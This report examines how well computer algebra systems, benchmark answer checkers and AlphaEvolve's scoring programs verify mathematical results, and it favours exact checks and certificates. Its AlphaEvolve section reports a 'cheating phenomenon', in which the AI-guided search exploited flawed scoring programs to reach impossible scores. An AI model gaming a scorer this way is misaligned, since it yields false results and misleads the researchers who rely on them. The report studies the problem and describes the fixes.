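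Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" when the team entered 3/2, but 0.398942 when they entered 1.5. That number is the value left if the difficult term counts as zero, and a user would have no reason to doubt it. Mathematica's `Limit` command gave the correct answer, 0, and Wolfram's developers recommended using it. Mathematica still behaved this way in September 2021, and the team leaves open whether to call it a bug.

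### Conditions that disappear from integrals

Mathematica can attach a condition to the result of an integral, and users can turn this feature off. For the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity, it returned the correct function, Γ(0, z), on condition that z is a positive real number. With conditions turned off, it returned Γ(0, z) + ln z, which is wrong even for every positive z except 1, where ln z = 0. A test at z = 1 would therefore miss the error. At z = 2, the true value is about 0.049, and the wrong formula gives about 0.742.

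The team turned conditions off because even a valid condition could prevent tests at complex values. For another integral, Mathematica returned J₀(|z|) for real z, although the simpler answer J₀(z) is correct for every complex z. With conditions off, it gave the simpler answer. No single setting worked for every integral, and a person or an AI that turns conditions off to get a cleaner formula may not notice when the formula is wrong.

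### No program can always recognise zero

Checking whether two formulas are equal amounts to checking whether their difference is zero. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can do this for every formula built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Any program that always gives an answer will therefore be wrong for at least one of these formulas.

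The function sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula can use sines to test whether its inputs are whole numbers. Richardson's proof uses this to construct formulas, each of which is zero everywhere exactly when a corresponding equation has no whole-number solutions. No algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have solutions, so none can decide in general whether the formulas are zero everywhere.

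The theorem doesn't rule out reliable methods for narrower classes. For example, a program can always decide whether a number built from fractions and roots is zero. For the wider class, a system will sometimes fail to recognise a zero. This can also cause errors in other calculations, such as when a program solving equations divides by a complicated expression that it failed to identify as zero.

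Strickland (2018), in *Uniformization of Embedded Surfaces*, used Maple to check a very large number of formulas about a family of curved surfaces. In a few cases he had other reasons to believe that an expression was zero but could not get Maple to simplify it to zero, so he evaluated it to 100 digits at various points. This check is much stricter than the 0.001 tolerance in the handbook comparison and gives strong evidence, but it isn't a proof.

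### Two errors in Maple's elliptic functions

Strickland found one significant bug in Maple. For certain ranges of z, Maple incorrectly computed ℘′(z), the derivative of the Weierstrass function ℘(z). This function repeats its values in two directions across the complex plane and is important in the theory of elliptic curves. Strickland noticed almost at once that his results were inconsistent, though he took some time to find the cause. Noticing the problem so soon made him more confident that any other bugs would also have been noticed quickly.

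That is reasonable for his project, in which many formulas depended on one another. The function and its derivative also satisfy a standard equation,

(℘′)² = 4℘³ − g₂℘ − g₃,

where g₂ and g₃ are constants, so a value of ℘′ with the wrong size would fail this test. A value with only the wrong sign would pass, because the equation squares it. Someone who asked Maple for a single value of ℘′ and did no further checks would have had no warning.

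An older error affected elliptic integrals, which first arose in calculating the length of an ellipse. McLarnan (2001), in *Bug in Elliptic Integral, Maple V to Maple 8*, reported that Maple gave 1.80 + 0.62i for one of them when the correct value was 0.27 + 0.97i. Few people need such a value directly, but Maple also used these functions to solve simpler problems. For the integral of √((x² + 1)/(x + 2)) from −1 to 5, it returned a correct formula containing four elliptic integrals but computed two of them wrongly. The result was 14.18 + 4.70i, although the function is real and positive over the whole interval. Numerical integration gave about 7.28.

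Another user, Frederic Pascal, blamed rounding errors, but they don't explain the answer of 14.18. Rounding can cause large errors, and Pascal pointed out that Maple gave 2.0 for the integral of x¹⁰/(x + 10) from 0 to 1, whose true value is about 0.0083, because it had subtracted huge numbers that were nearly equal. But when he evaluated McLarnan's integral with the same ten digits of precision, he got 7.277500973, which is correct to eight digits. A third user reproduced the wrong answer.

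### Automated testing since 2025

The software in the handbook comparison is about six years old, so its errors are weak evidence about current versions. More recent test collections mostly measure how many problems a system can solve. In October 2025, *Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (2025) tested systems on 25,416 differential equations, with a three-minute limit for each. Maple solved 96.1%, Mathematica 94.9% and SymPy 70.6%. A returned solution may be wrong, so these percentages are not accuracy rates.

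*Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests* (Abbasi, 2025) describes a similar collection for integrals. The 2023 edition had 85,963 integrals and covered eight systems, but it verified the answers of only Mathematica, Maple and Rubi (an add-on for Mathematica). According to *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025), Maplesoft also keeps a private set of integrals that includes problems from past bug reports and user queries, which should help keep old errors from returning.

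AI agents can now look for errors directly in the source code. In June 2026, Ryu, an applied mathematician at UCLA, told SymPy's developers that he and his students had examined parts of the code with OpenAI's coding agent Codex (Ryu 2026, *AI-assisted SymPy audit*). They found many "relatively simple correctness issues" and verified each one themselves. Ryu believed many were new, but Oscar Benjamin, a SymPy developer, thought many were probably known already and warned that some would be hard to fix.

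SymPy had 4,690 open issues at the time, and Benjamin said reviewers were ignoring most changes proposed by newcomers because there were too many. He had objected more strongly in March, when a doctoral student posted reports from an automated testing tool without checking them carefully enough. The student then resubmitted two reports that two developers had verified. In the discussion that followed (Fu, 2026, *Intent and transparency about my research on automated regression testing*), Benjamin replied that one report concerned a problem already fixed and the other was not really a bug.

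*PROBE* (2026) measured this mismatch across software in general. Its setups covered ten AI models, and the best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of the agents' reports in any setup matched such a bug. Many of the other reports described real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. The agents reported unusually many small errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. Maintainers of most programs may reasonably put off fixing these, but in a computer algebra system a wrong comparison can lead to a wrong theorem.

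Users can partly protect themselves by first running a tool on problems with known answers. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes joint work by people and AI in which the team made this a rule. One routine in a computer algebra library, meant to find equations satisfied by sums and integrals, failed on the examples in the library's documentation. Without this test, the team would have blamed the mathematics for the routine's failures.

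## Symbolic programs that grade AI answers

An answer checker has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, which is a smaller version of the handbook problem. Most answers are short, often a single number, but models write them in many ways. Developers also run checkers on far more answers than anyone could read.

### From a response to a verdict

A model's response may be several pages long, so the checker first has to find the final answer. Math-Verify, a free checker from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, searches for it with text patterns. According to its documentation, the program tries the most specific patterns first and prefers the last match. It then normalizes the answer, or rewrites it in a standard form. For example, it turns "10 cm" into 10 and "10%" into 0.1, and repairs broken LaTeX such as "frac13", which becomes 1/3. Finally, it converts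 the result into a SymPy expression.

The program starts with the quickest test, which is whether the two strings match. This test fails if the reference answer is x² + x and the model wrote x(x + 1). For numbers, the program can check whether the values agree to a set precision, so it can accept 0.333333 for 1/3. For formulas, it uses SymPy to check whether their difference simplifies to zero. Here x² + x − x(x + 1) simplifies to zero, so the answer passes. By Richardson's theorem, no program can do this for every formula, and Math-Verify stops long computations after a time limit.

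Other checkers use less algebra. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares answers mainly as strings for one set of competition problems, and its rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different.

Equality isn't always the right test, because a model asked to compute 37 × 48 could reply "37 × 48", which equals the correct answer. Math-Verify guards against one version of this problem. If the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2, because a model asked to solve an inequality could repeat the question. But it accepts the interval when the reference answer is the inequality.

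A model's score can depend more on how the grading program finds the answer in a response than on how it compares that answer with the correct one. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model's saved responses to 1,319 school-level word problems with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, since a rule can also pick up the right number by luck.

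Hugging Face's public ranking of models had a similar problem. The company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the old checker required every response to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer. It often missed answers that a model had put in a box instead, and it couldn't read "(23)" or "100%". When the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models with a new checker, Math-Verify, the average score on 1,324 hard problems rose by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled.

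### Rewrites with a known verdict

Measuring a checker's errors normally requires someone to decide which of its verdicts were wrong, and that person can make mistakes too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this problem by constructing test answers already known to be correct or wrong. Adding a full stop to a correct answer leaves it correct, so a checker that rejects the new version has made a false rejection. Accepting a correct whole number after 1 has been added to it is a false acceptance, because the answer is now wrong.

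The September 2026 audit applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 3,000 of the reference answers came from public collections of problems. Xin, an independent researcher, generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the public answers.

Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one reading only LaTeX and the other only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, which comes from DeepSeek's work on mathematical models, tidies up the strings and compares them. The fourth is a cascade of three tests. It accepts an answer if the strings match, if the numbers differ by no more than 1 part in 10,000, or if SymPy finds the expressions equal. (Xin calls all four widely used but names no project that uses the cascade.)

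Some checkers only compare answers and aren't designed to extract them from a box, so Xin scored each checker only on the forms within its scope. Every answer counted in this table was correct, so a perfect checker would have accepted them all.

| Checker | Correct answers tested | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-test cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
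| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The simplest program did best, partly because Xin excluded sets and unreduced fractions from its score. It rejected all 2,696 of those answers, and including them would lower its acceptance rate to 87%, level with the cascade. Without the generated answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin writes that the order of the checkers stays the same, but the top two change places.

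The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of all 31,266 pairs of reference answer and rewrite. The comparison is a little unfair because 8,313 of those pairs are outside the scope of the plain-expression configuration. But even if the two disagreed on all 8,313, they must also have disagreed on nearly a third of the rest.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of false rejections in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain-expression configuration. For example, the LaTeX configuration accepted the LaTeX code for 1/2 but rejected the same code with a full stop or a line break after it.

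These shares partly reflect Xin's choice of tests, because half of the pairs tested whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those pairs and 37.5% of the pairs with sets, but the audit contained only 634 pairs with sets. Handling full stops properly would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't help much on a benchmark whose answers include many sets.

### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

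The cascade never rejected a correct answer, but it was the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one. Its number test uses a relative tolerance, so the permitted error grows with the size of the reference answer. The difference between 10,001 and 10,000 is 1/10,000 of the reference answer, which is just within the limit. The difference between 1,001 and 1,000 is 1/1,000 of the reference answer, which is ten times the limit.

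The results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers it judged when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false acceptance rate was 16.0%, but this depends entirely on the share of large answers in the test. On the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the rate would be zero. On problems that ask for the number of ways to arrange many objects, it could be close to 100%. For a 20-digit answer, a model would need to get only about the first four digits right.

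SymPy would have calculated that 10,001 − 10,000 is 1, not 0. But the cascade accepts an answer as soon as one test succeeds, and the numerical test comes before the symbolic one. A stricter test at the end of such a cascade can't undo an earlier acceptance.

Checkers need some tolerance because people and models round their answers. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a checker that accepts two answers as equal only if it can formally prove that they are, and it rejected 0.4667 for 7/15. The cascade's tolerance would allow that answer. Another checker, symeval, has a default relative tolerance of 1 part in a billion, which is too strict to accept 0.4667. A relative tolerance of this size would still allow off-by-one errors in answers of a billion or more. A better rule would compare whole numbers exactly and allow rounding only when one of the answers is a decimal. Allowing for rounding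 is even riskier in programs that score attempts at optimization records, where a new record may beat the old one by less than the tolerance.

### Answers without a verdict

The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers because it failed to parse them. These included all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, and all 634 answers with sets. The cascade's false rejection rate is 12.7% if parsing failures count as rejections and zero if they don't. The first figure doesn't show that the cascade accepted every correct answer it could parse, and the second leaves out that a model that wrote 12/36 would have received no credit. Fixing the cascade requires a better parser, whereas Math-Verify needs a different fix because it rejects correct answers that it has processed.

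Xin therefore reports coverage, which is the share of answers that received any verdict, and the share of those answers that were accepted.

The distinction matters even more for wrong answers, because a checker that crashed on every one would have a false acceptance rate of 0% without having judged any of them. Xin enters "N/A" in such cases.

Missing verdicts can also make two checkers look more alike than they are. String comparison and the cascade disagreed on 0.4% of the 27,299 pairs that both judged. The cascade gave no verdict on the other 3,967 pairs, which include all the unreduced fractions and sets. String comparison rejected every one of those.

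Studies often count a missing verdict as a wrong answer. *Auditing the Judge* counts a response with no boxed answer as wrong. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), which used a language model as its answer checker, scored one answer as incorrect because the call to the checker had failed. Cutting responses off too early can affect scores much more. When Verma limited responses to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), 59.2% of them were cut off and the model scored 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same model scored 93.18% on the same problems.

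### Error rates on real answers

The audit's percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, because models don't put stray punctuation or line breaks around half of their answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi collected error rates measured on models' own responses. They conclude that rule-based answer checkers, which use fixed code instead of a language model, fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

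In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on one model's responses to problems from four datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the checkers wrongly rejected between 7% and 14% of the correct responses. About 99% or more of the responses they accepted were correct.

The false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong responses, so that last figure doesn't mean that the rate was 1%. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are correct and the checker accepts 616 of these. If 1.2% of everything it accepts is wrong, it has accepted seven or eight of the 300 wrong responses, or about 2.5%. If the model had got more answers right, the same 1.2% would correspond to a higher false acceptance rate.

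The survey also cites a seemingly much worse figure from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this as a share of all the model's responses. The team had generated about a million responses, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all the others, it rejected 87,000 of roughly 860,000 correct responses, a false rejection rate of about 10%. This is in line with Huang and colleagues, and close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi quote from a study of 500 competition problems, in which the checker made no false acceptances.

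The studies therefore disagree partly because their percentages are shares of different totals, but real differences remain. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the simplest checker accepted 92% of the correct responses on the easiest dataset and 78% on the hardest. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58%. Stronger models also had more of their correct answers rejected, because they solve problems with more complicated answers. One problem asked for the number of points inside an n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross. The reference answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The model wrote the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and the checker marked it wrong.

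The causes of false rejections also depend on the answers being checked. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality. Xin treated added text such as "The answer is" as a matter of each checker's scope and didn't count it as an error, so Xin's audit could not have found the same leading cause.

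The same checker can behave differently from one study to the next. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that Math-Verify failed to recognise two LaTeX forms of 1/4 that differ only in the fraction's printed size. In Xin's audit, the LaTeX configuration accepted nearly all of the 4,146 rewrites in the fraction-format group, while the plain-expression configuration rejected 94% of them. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a checker's version, settings and coverage along with its name.

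Rule-based checkers sometimes accept wrong answers as well as rejecting correct ones. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports both errors in the official grader of one benchmark and replaces that grader with Math-Verify. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares five rule-based checkers and reports higher rates of both errors for two of them. It also warns that parsing can change the reference answer, in which case the checker compares the model's answer with the wrong reference.

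Huang et al. and Xu et al. both used language models to decide which responses were correct. This could have distorted their results, but manual checks suggest that the effect was small. Human annotators agreed closely with the labels in a sample of 1,000 responses from Huang et al., and Xu et al. found one mistake among 200 responses that their models had labelled correct. All these rates come from fixed sets of responses, and they may change during training as a model learns what the checker accepts.

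### What the audit did not test

Xin tested only open-source checkers, and did not train a model with them or estimate how their errors affect any model's benchmark score. Xin reports false acceptances only for numbers that are off by one. The other three checkers rejected all of these numbers, but they might still accept an answer with a wrong sign or a missing solution.

The audit also did not test Math-Verify in the configuration that Hugging Face recommends for models' answers, which reads both LaTeX and plain expressions. Xin describes the LaTeX-only configuration as the default, but according to the Hugging Face documentation, the combined configuration is the default. It may well accept more answers than either configuration did alone.

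According to the same documentation, Math-Verify finds LaTeX only inside certain markers, such as dollar signs or a box. Xin's printed examples have none of these markers, and Xin doesn't say whether the test added them. If the test didn't, some of the false rejections come from how the audit called the program. Xin has released the rewrites and the individual verdicts, so developers can settle this and run the same test on their own configuration.

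## AlphaEvolve and scoring programs that round numbers

An answer checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 makes a mistake only when a model happens to give that answer. The same tolerance does more damage in a program that scores thousands of attempts and keeps the best one, because an attempt that benefits from the error can beat every correct one. AlphaEvolve selects attempts this way. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the system in May 2025 and said it had improved the best known solution in about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems.

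A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program. A language model writes variations on the starting program, and the scoring program runs each one and gives it a number, such as the density of a packing of circles. The best programs go back to the language model, which varies them again. Often each program searches for a good arrangement for perhaps 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best one it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore produce millions of candidate arrangements that no person looks at.

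In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In most, the goal is to find an object, such as a set of points or a function, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the setup instead of solving the problem. They describe several cases and what they changed, but don't count how often this happened.

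### High scores from bad measurements

The first problem was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Earlier work had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high.

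The team says next time they would allow only functions made of flat steps, with a fixed step width and a limited height. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, so the scoring program can't miss changes between sample points. They used step functions for several related problems and improved on all the earlier bounds.

Another scoring program approximated a curve with straight lines. The problem asks how few triangles a large graph (a network of nodes joined by edges) can contain for a given density of edges. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made up largely of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs, each giving one point on or above this curve. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller areas. But a straight line between two points on an upward bulge passes below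 the bulge. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the measured area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which no valid answer can achieve.

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds that always hold. Removing edges can't create triangles, and adding edges raises triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. Suppose a graph has edge density 0.60 and triangle density 0.15. Then the minimum triangle density is at most 0.15 at edge density 0.59 and at most 0.18 at 0.61. The area under these bounds is never smaller than the area under the true curve, so the new score can slightly underrate a good set of graphs but can't make any set look better than possible. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the known curve.

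In one problem, the team wanted a polynomial whose largest absolute value on a circle was as small as possible, and they estimated that value by sampling points on the circle. The largest sampled value can't exceed the true maximum, so any sampling error makes the polynomial look better than it is. They checked the final polynomials with more points, which makes a large error unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

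Rounding can also cause a scoring program to give wrong scores. The team looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders may come closest very far away, where small rounding errors have large effects, so the scoring program required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. Another problem was to find how often points can lie on lines. No tolerance is safe in this problem, because a point that misses a line by even a tiny amount is not on it. The team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which a program can test exactly. However, some arrangements of points and lines don't fit on a whole-number grid, so the search could never find them.

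An unexpected score doesn't always mean that the scoring program is wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results differed from the answer the team expected because the team had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to add up to zero.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, reports that revising the setup until it matched the mathematical goal took more time than anything else.

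### Exact arithmetic and interval arithmetic

Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits and round the result of every operation. Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by keeping whole numbers and fractions in full, so that 1/3 stays 1/3. It is slower, and the fractions can become very long, for example when a program computes a determinant by elimination. It also can't represent √2 or most logarithms, because they aren't fractions.

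Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. To add two ranges, the program adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. To multiply them, it computes the four products of their ends and takes the smallest and the largest. It always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value stays inside the range.

For example, suppose two coins of radius 1 lie on a table, one with its centre at (0, 0) and the other at (1.7, 1.05). They overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. By Pythagoras, the distance is the square root of 1.7² + 1.05². This table shows the calculation with three significant digits.

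| Step | True value | Ordinary rounding | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7² | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.89 to 2.89 |
| 1.05² | 1.1025 | 1.10 | 1.10 to 1.11 |
| Sum | 3.9925 | 3.99 | 3.99 to 4.00 |
| Square root | 1.9981… | 2.00 | 1.99 to 2.00 |

Ordinary rounding gives a distance of 2.00, so a program would accept the false claim that the coins don't overlap. Interval arithmetic can't settle whether they overlap, because its interval includes both 2 and numbers below 2. With four digits, the interval shrinks to between 1.997 and 1.999, which proves that the coins overlap. Exact arithmetic doesn't need the square root, because it can compare the squared distance, 3.9925, with 4.

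A program can combine the two methods. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) derived a limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow with their size. The search for a solution used ordinary rounding. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions, calculated with them exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction that was slightly too large or too small, whichever made the conditions harder to satisfy. Later work has improved on that limit, but the method of checking is still good.

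### Ranges that grow too wide

Interval arithmetic often gives ranges much wider than they need to be. Take the rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x), and apply it three times to a number between 0.30 and 0.31. The ranges, rounded outward, are:

- 0.828 to 0.868 after one step
- 0.437 to 0.598 after two steps
- 0.704 to 1.345 after three steps.

The actual result after three steps always lies between 0.994 and 1. The computed range is about 100 times too wide and includes values above 1, which the rule never produces. This error comes almost entirely from the formula containing x twice, not from rounding. Interval arithmetic treats x and 1 − x as if they could vary independently, so it multiplies the largest possible x by the largest possible 1 − x, although x can't be large when 1 − x is.

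Rewriting the formula as 1 − (2x − 1)² solves the problem, because x now appears only once. The first range becomes 0.84 to 0.8556, which is exact. Cutting the starting range into many small pieces and calculating with each separately also helps, but takes more computer time. Neither remedy works for every problem. *A numerical method for constructing the hyperbolic structure of complex Henon mappings*, which studies what happens when a rule in two complex variables is applied repeatedly, warns that most starting ranges become "tremendously large" after only a few steps.

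Using interval arithmetic throughout a search like AlphaEvolve's would slow down every evaluation and leave many good candidates undecided. Instead, a fast scoring program can look for candidates, and a rigorous one can check the few that matter. Georgiev and colleagues compared both kinds on a problem in Fourier analysis. They called the fast program, which rounded numbers, "leaky", and found that the one using fractions was slower but more reliable.

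### Tucker's proof of the Lorenz attractor

Mathematicians used intervals to turn computer experiments into proofs long before AlphaEvolve. In 1963 Edward Lorenz studied three equations from a simplified model of the weather. In his simulations, the solutions settled onto a set shaped like a butterfly's wings, now known as the Lorenz attractor, and nearby starting points soon moved far apart. The pictures became famous, but they were not a proof, because a simulation rounds at every step and equations like these magnify small errors until the computed solution may be far from the true one. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), the mathematician Stephen Smale made a rigorous proof the fourteenth of his 18 problems for the next century.

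Warwick Tucker's 2002 proof used Euler's method, which follows a solution by taking many short, straight steps. The true solution curves, so each step introduces an error in addition to any rounding error. Tucker's program calculated with ranges that allowed for both.

Tucker covered part of a plane with small rectangles, and his program tracked each one until it crossed the plane again, splitting it into smaller pieces when it grew too large. If every piece lands back inside the covered region, solutions that start there keep returning forever, so the program only had to follow them for one round trip. It also had to bound how much each piece stretched. Solutions that pass near the point where all three variables are zero can stay there for an arbitrarily long time, so no finite number of steps covers them all. Tucker used a theoretical argument for that region instead.

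*Statistical properties of Lorenz like flows, recent developments and perspectives* explains that the successful end of the calculation proves that the attractor exists. If the ranges had grown too wide, the program would have failed, leaving Tucker with no proof rather than a false one, as long as the program and the theory behind it were correct. The 2018 survey *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* calls Tucker's result the most celebrated in analysis to come from interval methods.

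### The 593 spheres

The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 in the plane, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three dimensions. The exact number in 11 dimensions is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, and the previous best was 592.

The scoring program placed each sphere's centre at distance 2 from the origin and added a penalty of 2 − d for every pair of centres whose distance d was less than 2. A valid arrangement has a total penalty of zero. But many of the spheres in a good arrangement touch, so their centres are exactly 2 apart and any rounding can make them seem to overlap. Georgiev and colleagues therefore accepted a penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ during the search, then used a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

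The exact version uses whole numbers. *GigaEvo* (2025), which presents an open-source system using the same formulation, describes the check. A point with integer coordinates gives each sphere's direction from the centre. The points can be at different distances from the origin, but any two must be at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin.

This condition guarantees that the directions of any two points from the origin are at least 60° apart, which is enough to keep two equal spheres from overlapping when they touch a central sphere of the same size. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between the two points is at least as long as either of the others. The angle opposite it, at the origin, is therefore the largest of the three and at least 60°.

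In three dimensions, the 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1 meet the condition. Each has squared distance 2 from the origin, and the smallest squared distance between any two is also 2. For 593 spheres, a program has to compute 593 squared distances from the origin and 175,528 squared distances between pairs, all of them whole numbers. Anyone with the list of coordinates can repeat the calculation without trusting AlphaEvolve or the program that guided its search.

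The check proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't rule out 594. Within a year, AI agents found a larger arrangement on a public platform where they compete and share partial results. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report that the platform's checking program at first used ordinary 16-digit arithmetic. This was too imprecise for the agents' nearly valid arrangements, so the team rebuilt the program to use 80 digits.

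One agent reduced the penalty for 594 spheres to about 10⁻⁵⁰. That is still not zero, and even a calculation to 80 digits can't distinguish a small enough overlap from none. The agent found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were mostly very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It set them to exactly those values, which made the arrangement provably valid. Agents then extended the method, and according to Together AI, which runs the platform, they had a valid arrangement of 604 spheres by April 11, 2026.

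Precision matters for the platform's other records too. The best known sum of the radii of 21 circles in a rectangle rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. A program that ignored overlaps of one part in a million could have accepted an invalid packing as the new record. Bianchi and colleagues also require a new leader to beat the old score by a minimum amount, partly so that rounding differences between computers don't change the ranking.

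### Results with and without an exact check

Some of AlphaEvolve's constructions have had no such check. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that certain polynomials have the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a design if its error was below 10⁻⁸, and they list several with fewer points than any in the literature. They call these high-precision candidates and suggest using interval software to prove that a true design lies nearby, but they leave this to future work. Such a proof may well succeed, but until then the new records are less certain than the 593-sphere result.

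The team took more care with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can get through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors they could not control, so they divided the space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. The proven figure is safer to quote, and it still exceeds their estimates for the two earlier candidates, about 1.74 and 1.77.

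### When AI speeds up the checker

An exact check can be so slow that it limits the search. Google's account of the work, *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, September 2025), describes how AlphaEvolve improved the checking program as well as the objects it checked.

The problem was to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is intractable in general, so computer scientists ask how close to the best an efficient algorithm can get. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best value is also intractable. AlphaEvolve found a small network, called a gadget, that lowers this limit to 98.7%. A general argument turns any suitable gadget into a theorem about networks of every size, so the new part of the proof is a finite object that a program can check.

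The gadget has 19 nodes, and some of its connections carry up to 1,429 times as much weight as others. There are about 275 billion ways to assign 19 nodes to four groups, so trying them all is very slow. AlphaEvolve rewrote the checking program to run 10,000 times faster. The new version used branch and bound, a technique that skips a whole set of cases after calculating that none of them can affect the result.

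A mistake in that calculation could make the program skip the one case that rules out a gadget. The fast checker would then accept a bad gadget, and the search would favour others like it. Nagda and colleagues therefore used the fast checker only during the search and checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm. Errors in AlphaEvolve's changes to the checker could still have made the search discard good gadgets, but the final check would have kept bad ones out of the theorem.

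Google says that this ensured the "absolute correctness" of the theorems. That slightly overstates the case, because the result still depends on the original program and on the argument from the gadget to the theorem. But people wrote both without AlphaEvolve's help, and the search could not change either.

AI agents now write exact checkers from scratch. For *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), published in November, an AI agent wrote and ran the search, wrote the exact verification program and prepared the manuscript. The human author proposed the problem and the approach, then checked the verification code and the accompanying result files. The verification program alone would not have been enough, because an agent that misunderstood the problem could have made the same mistake in both the search and the check. A program that compares whole-number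 distances is much easier for a person to read than the search code that produced the spheres.

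## Answers that carry a certificate, and the formal proof that ζ(3) is irrational

Computer scientists call a list like AlphaEvolve's 593 sphere positions a certificate. It lets a simple program, or a patient person, confirm an answer without trusting the program that found it.

Sometimes the answer is its own certificate. Harrison's *Combination and certification of proof tools* (2013) gives the example of 2³² + 1, which is not prime. Factoring large numbers takes complicated, heavily optimised code, but anyone can check the factors 641 and 6,700,417 by multiplying them to get 4,294,967,297, or 2³² + 1.

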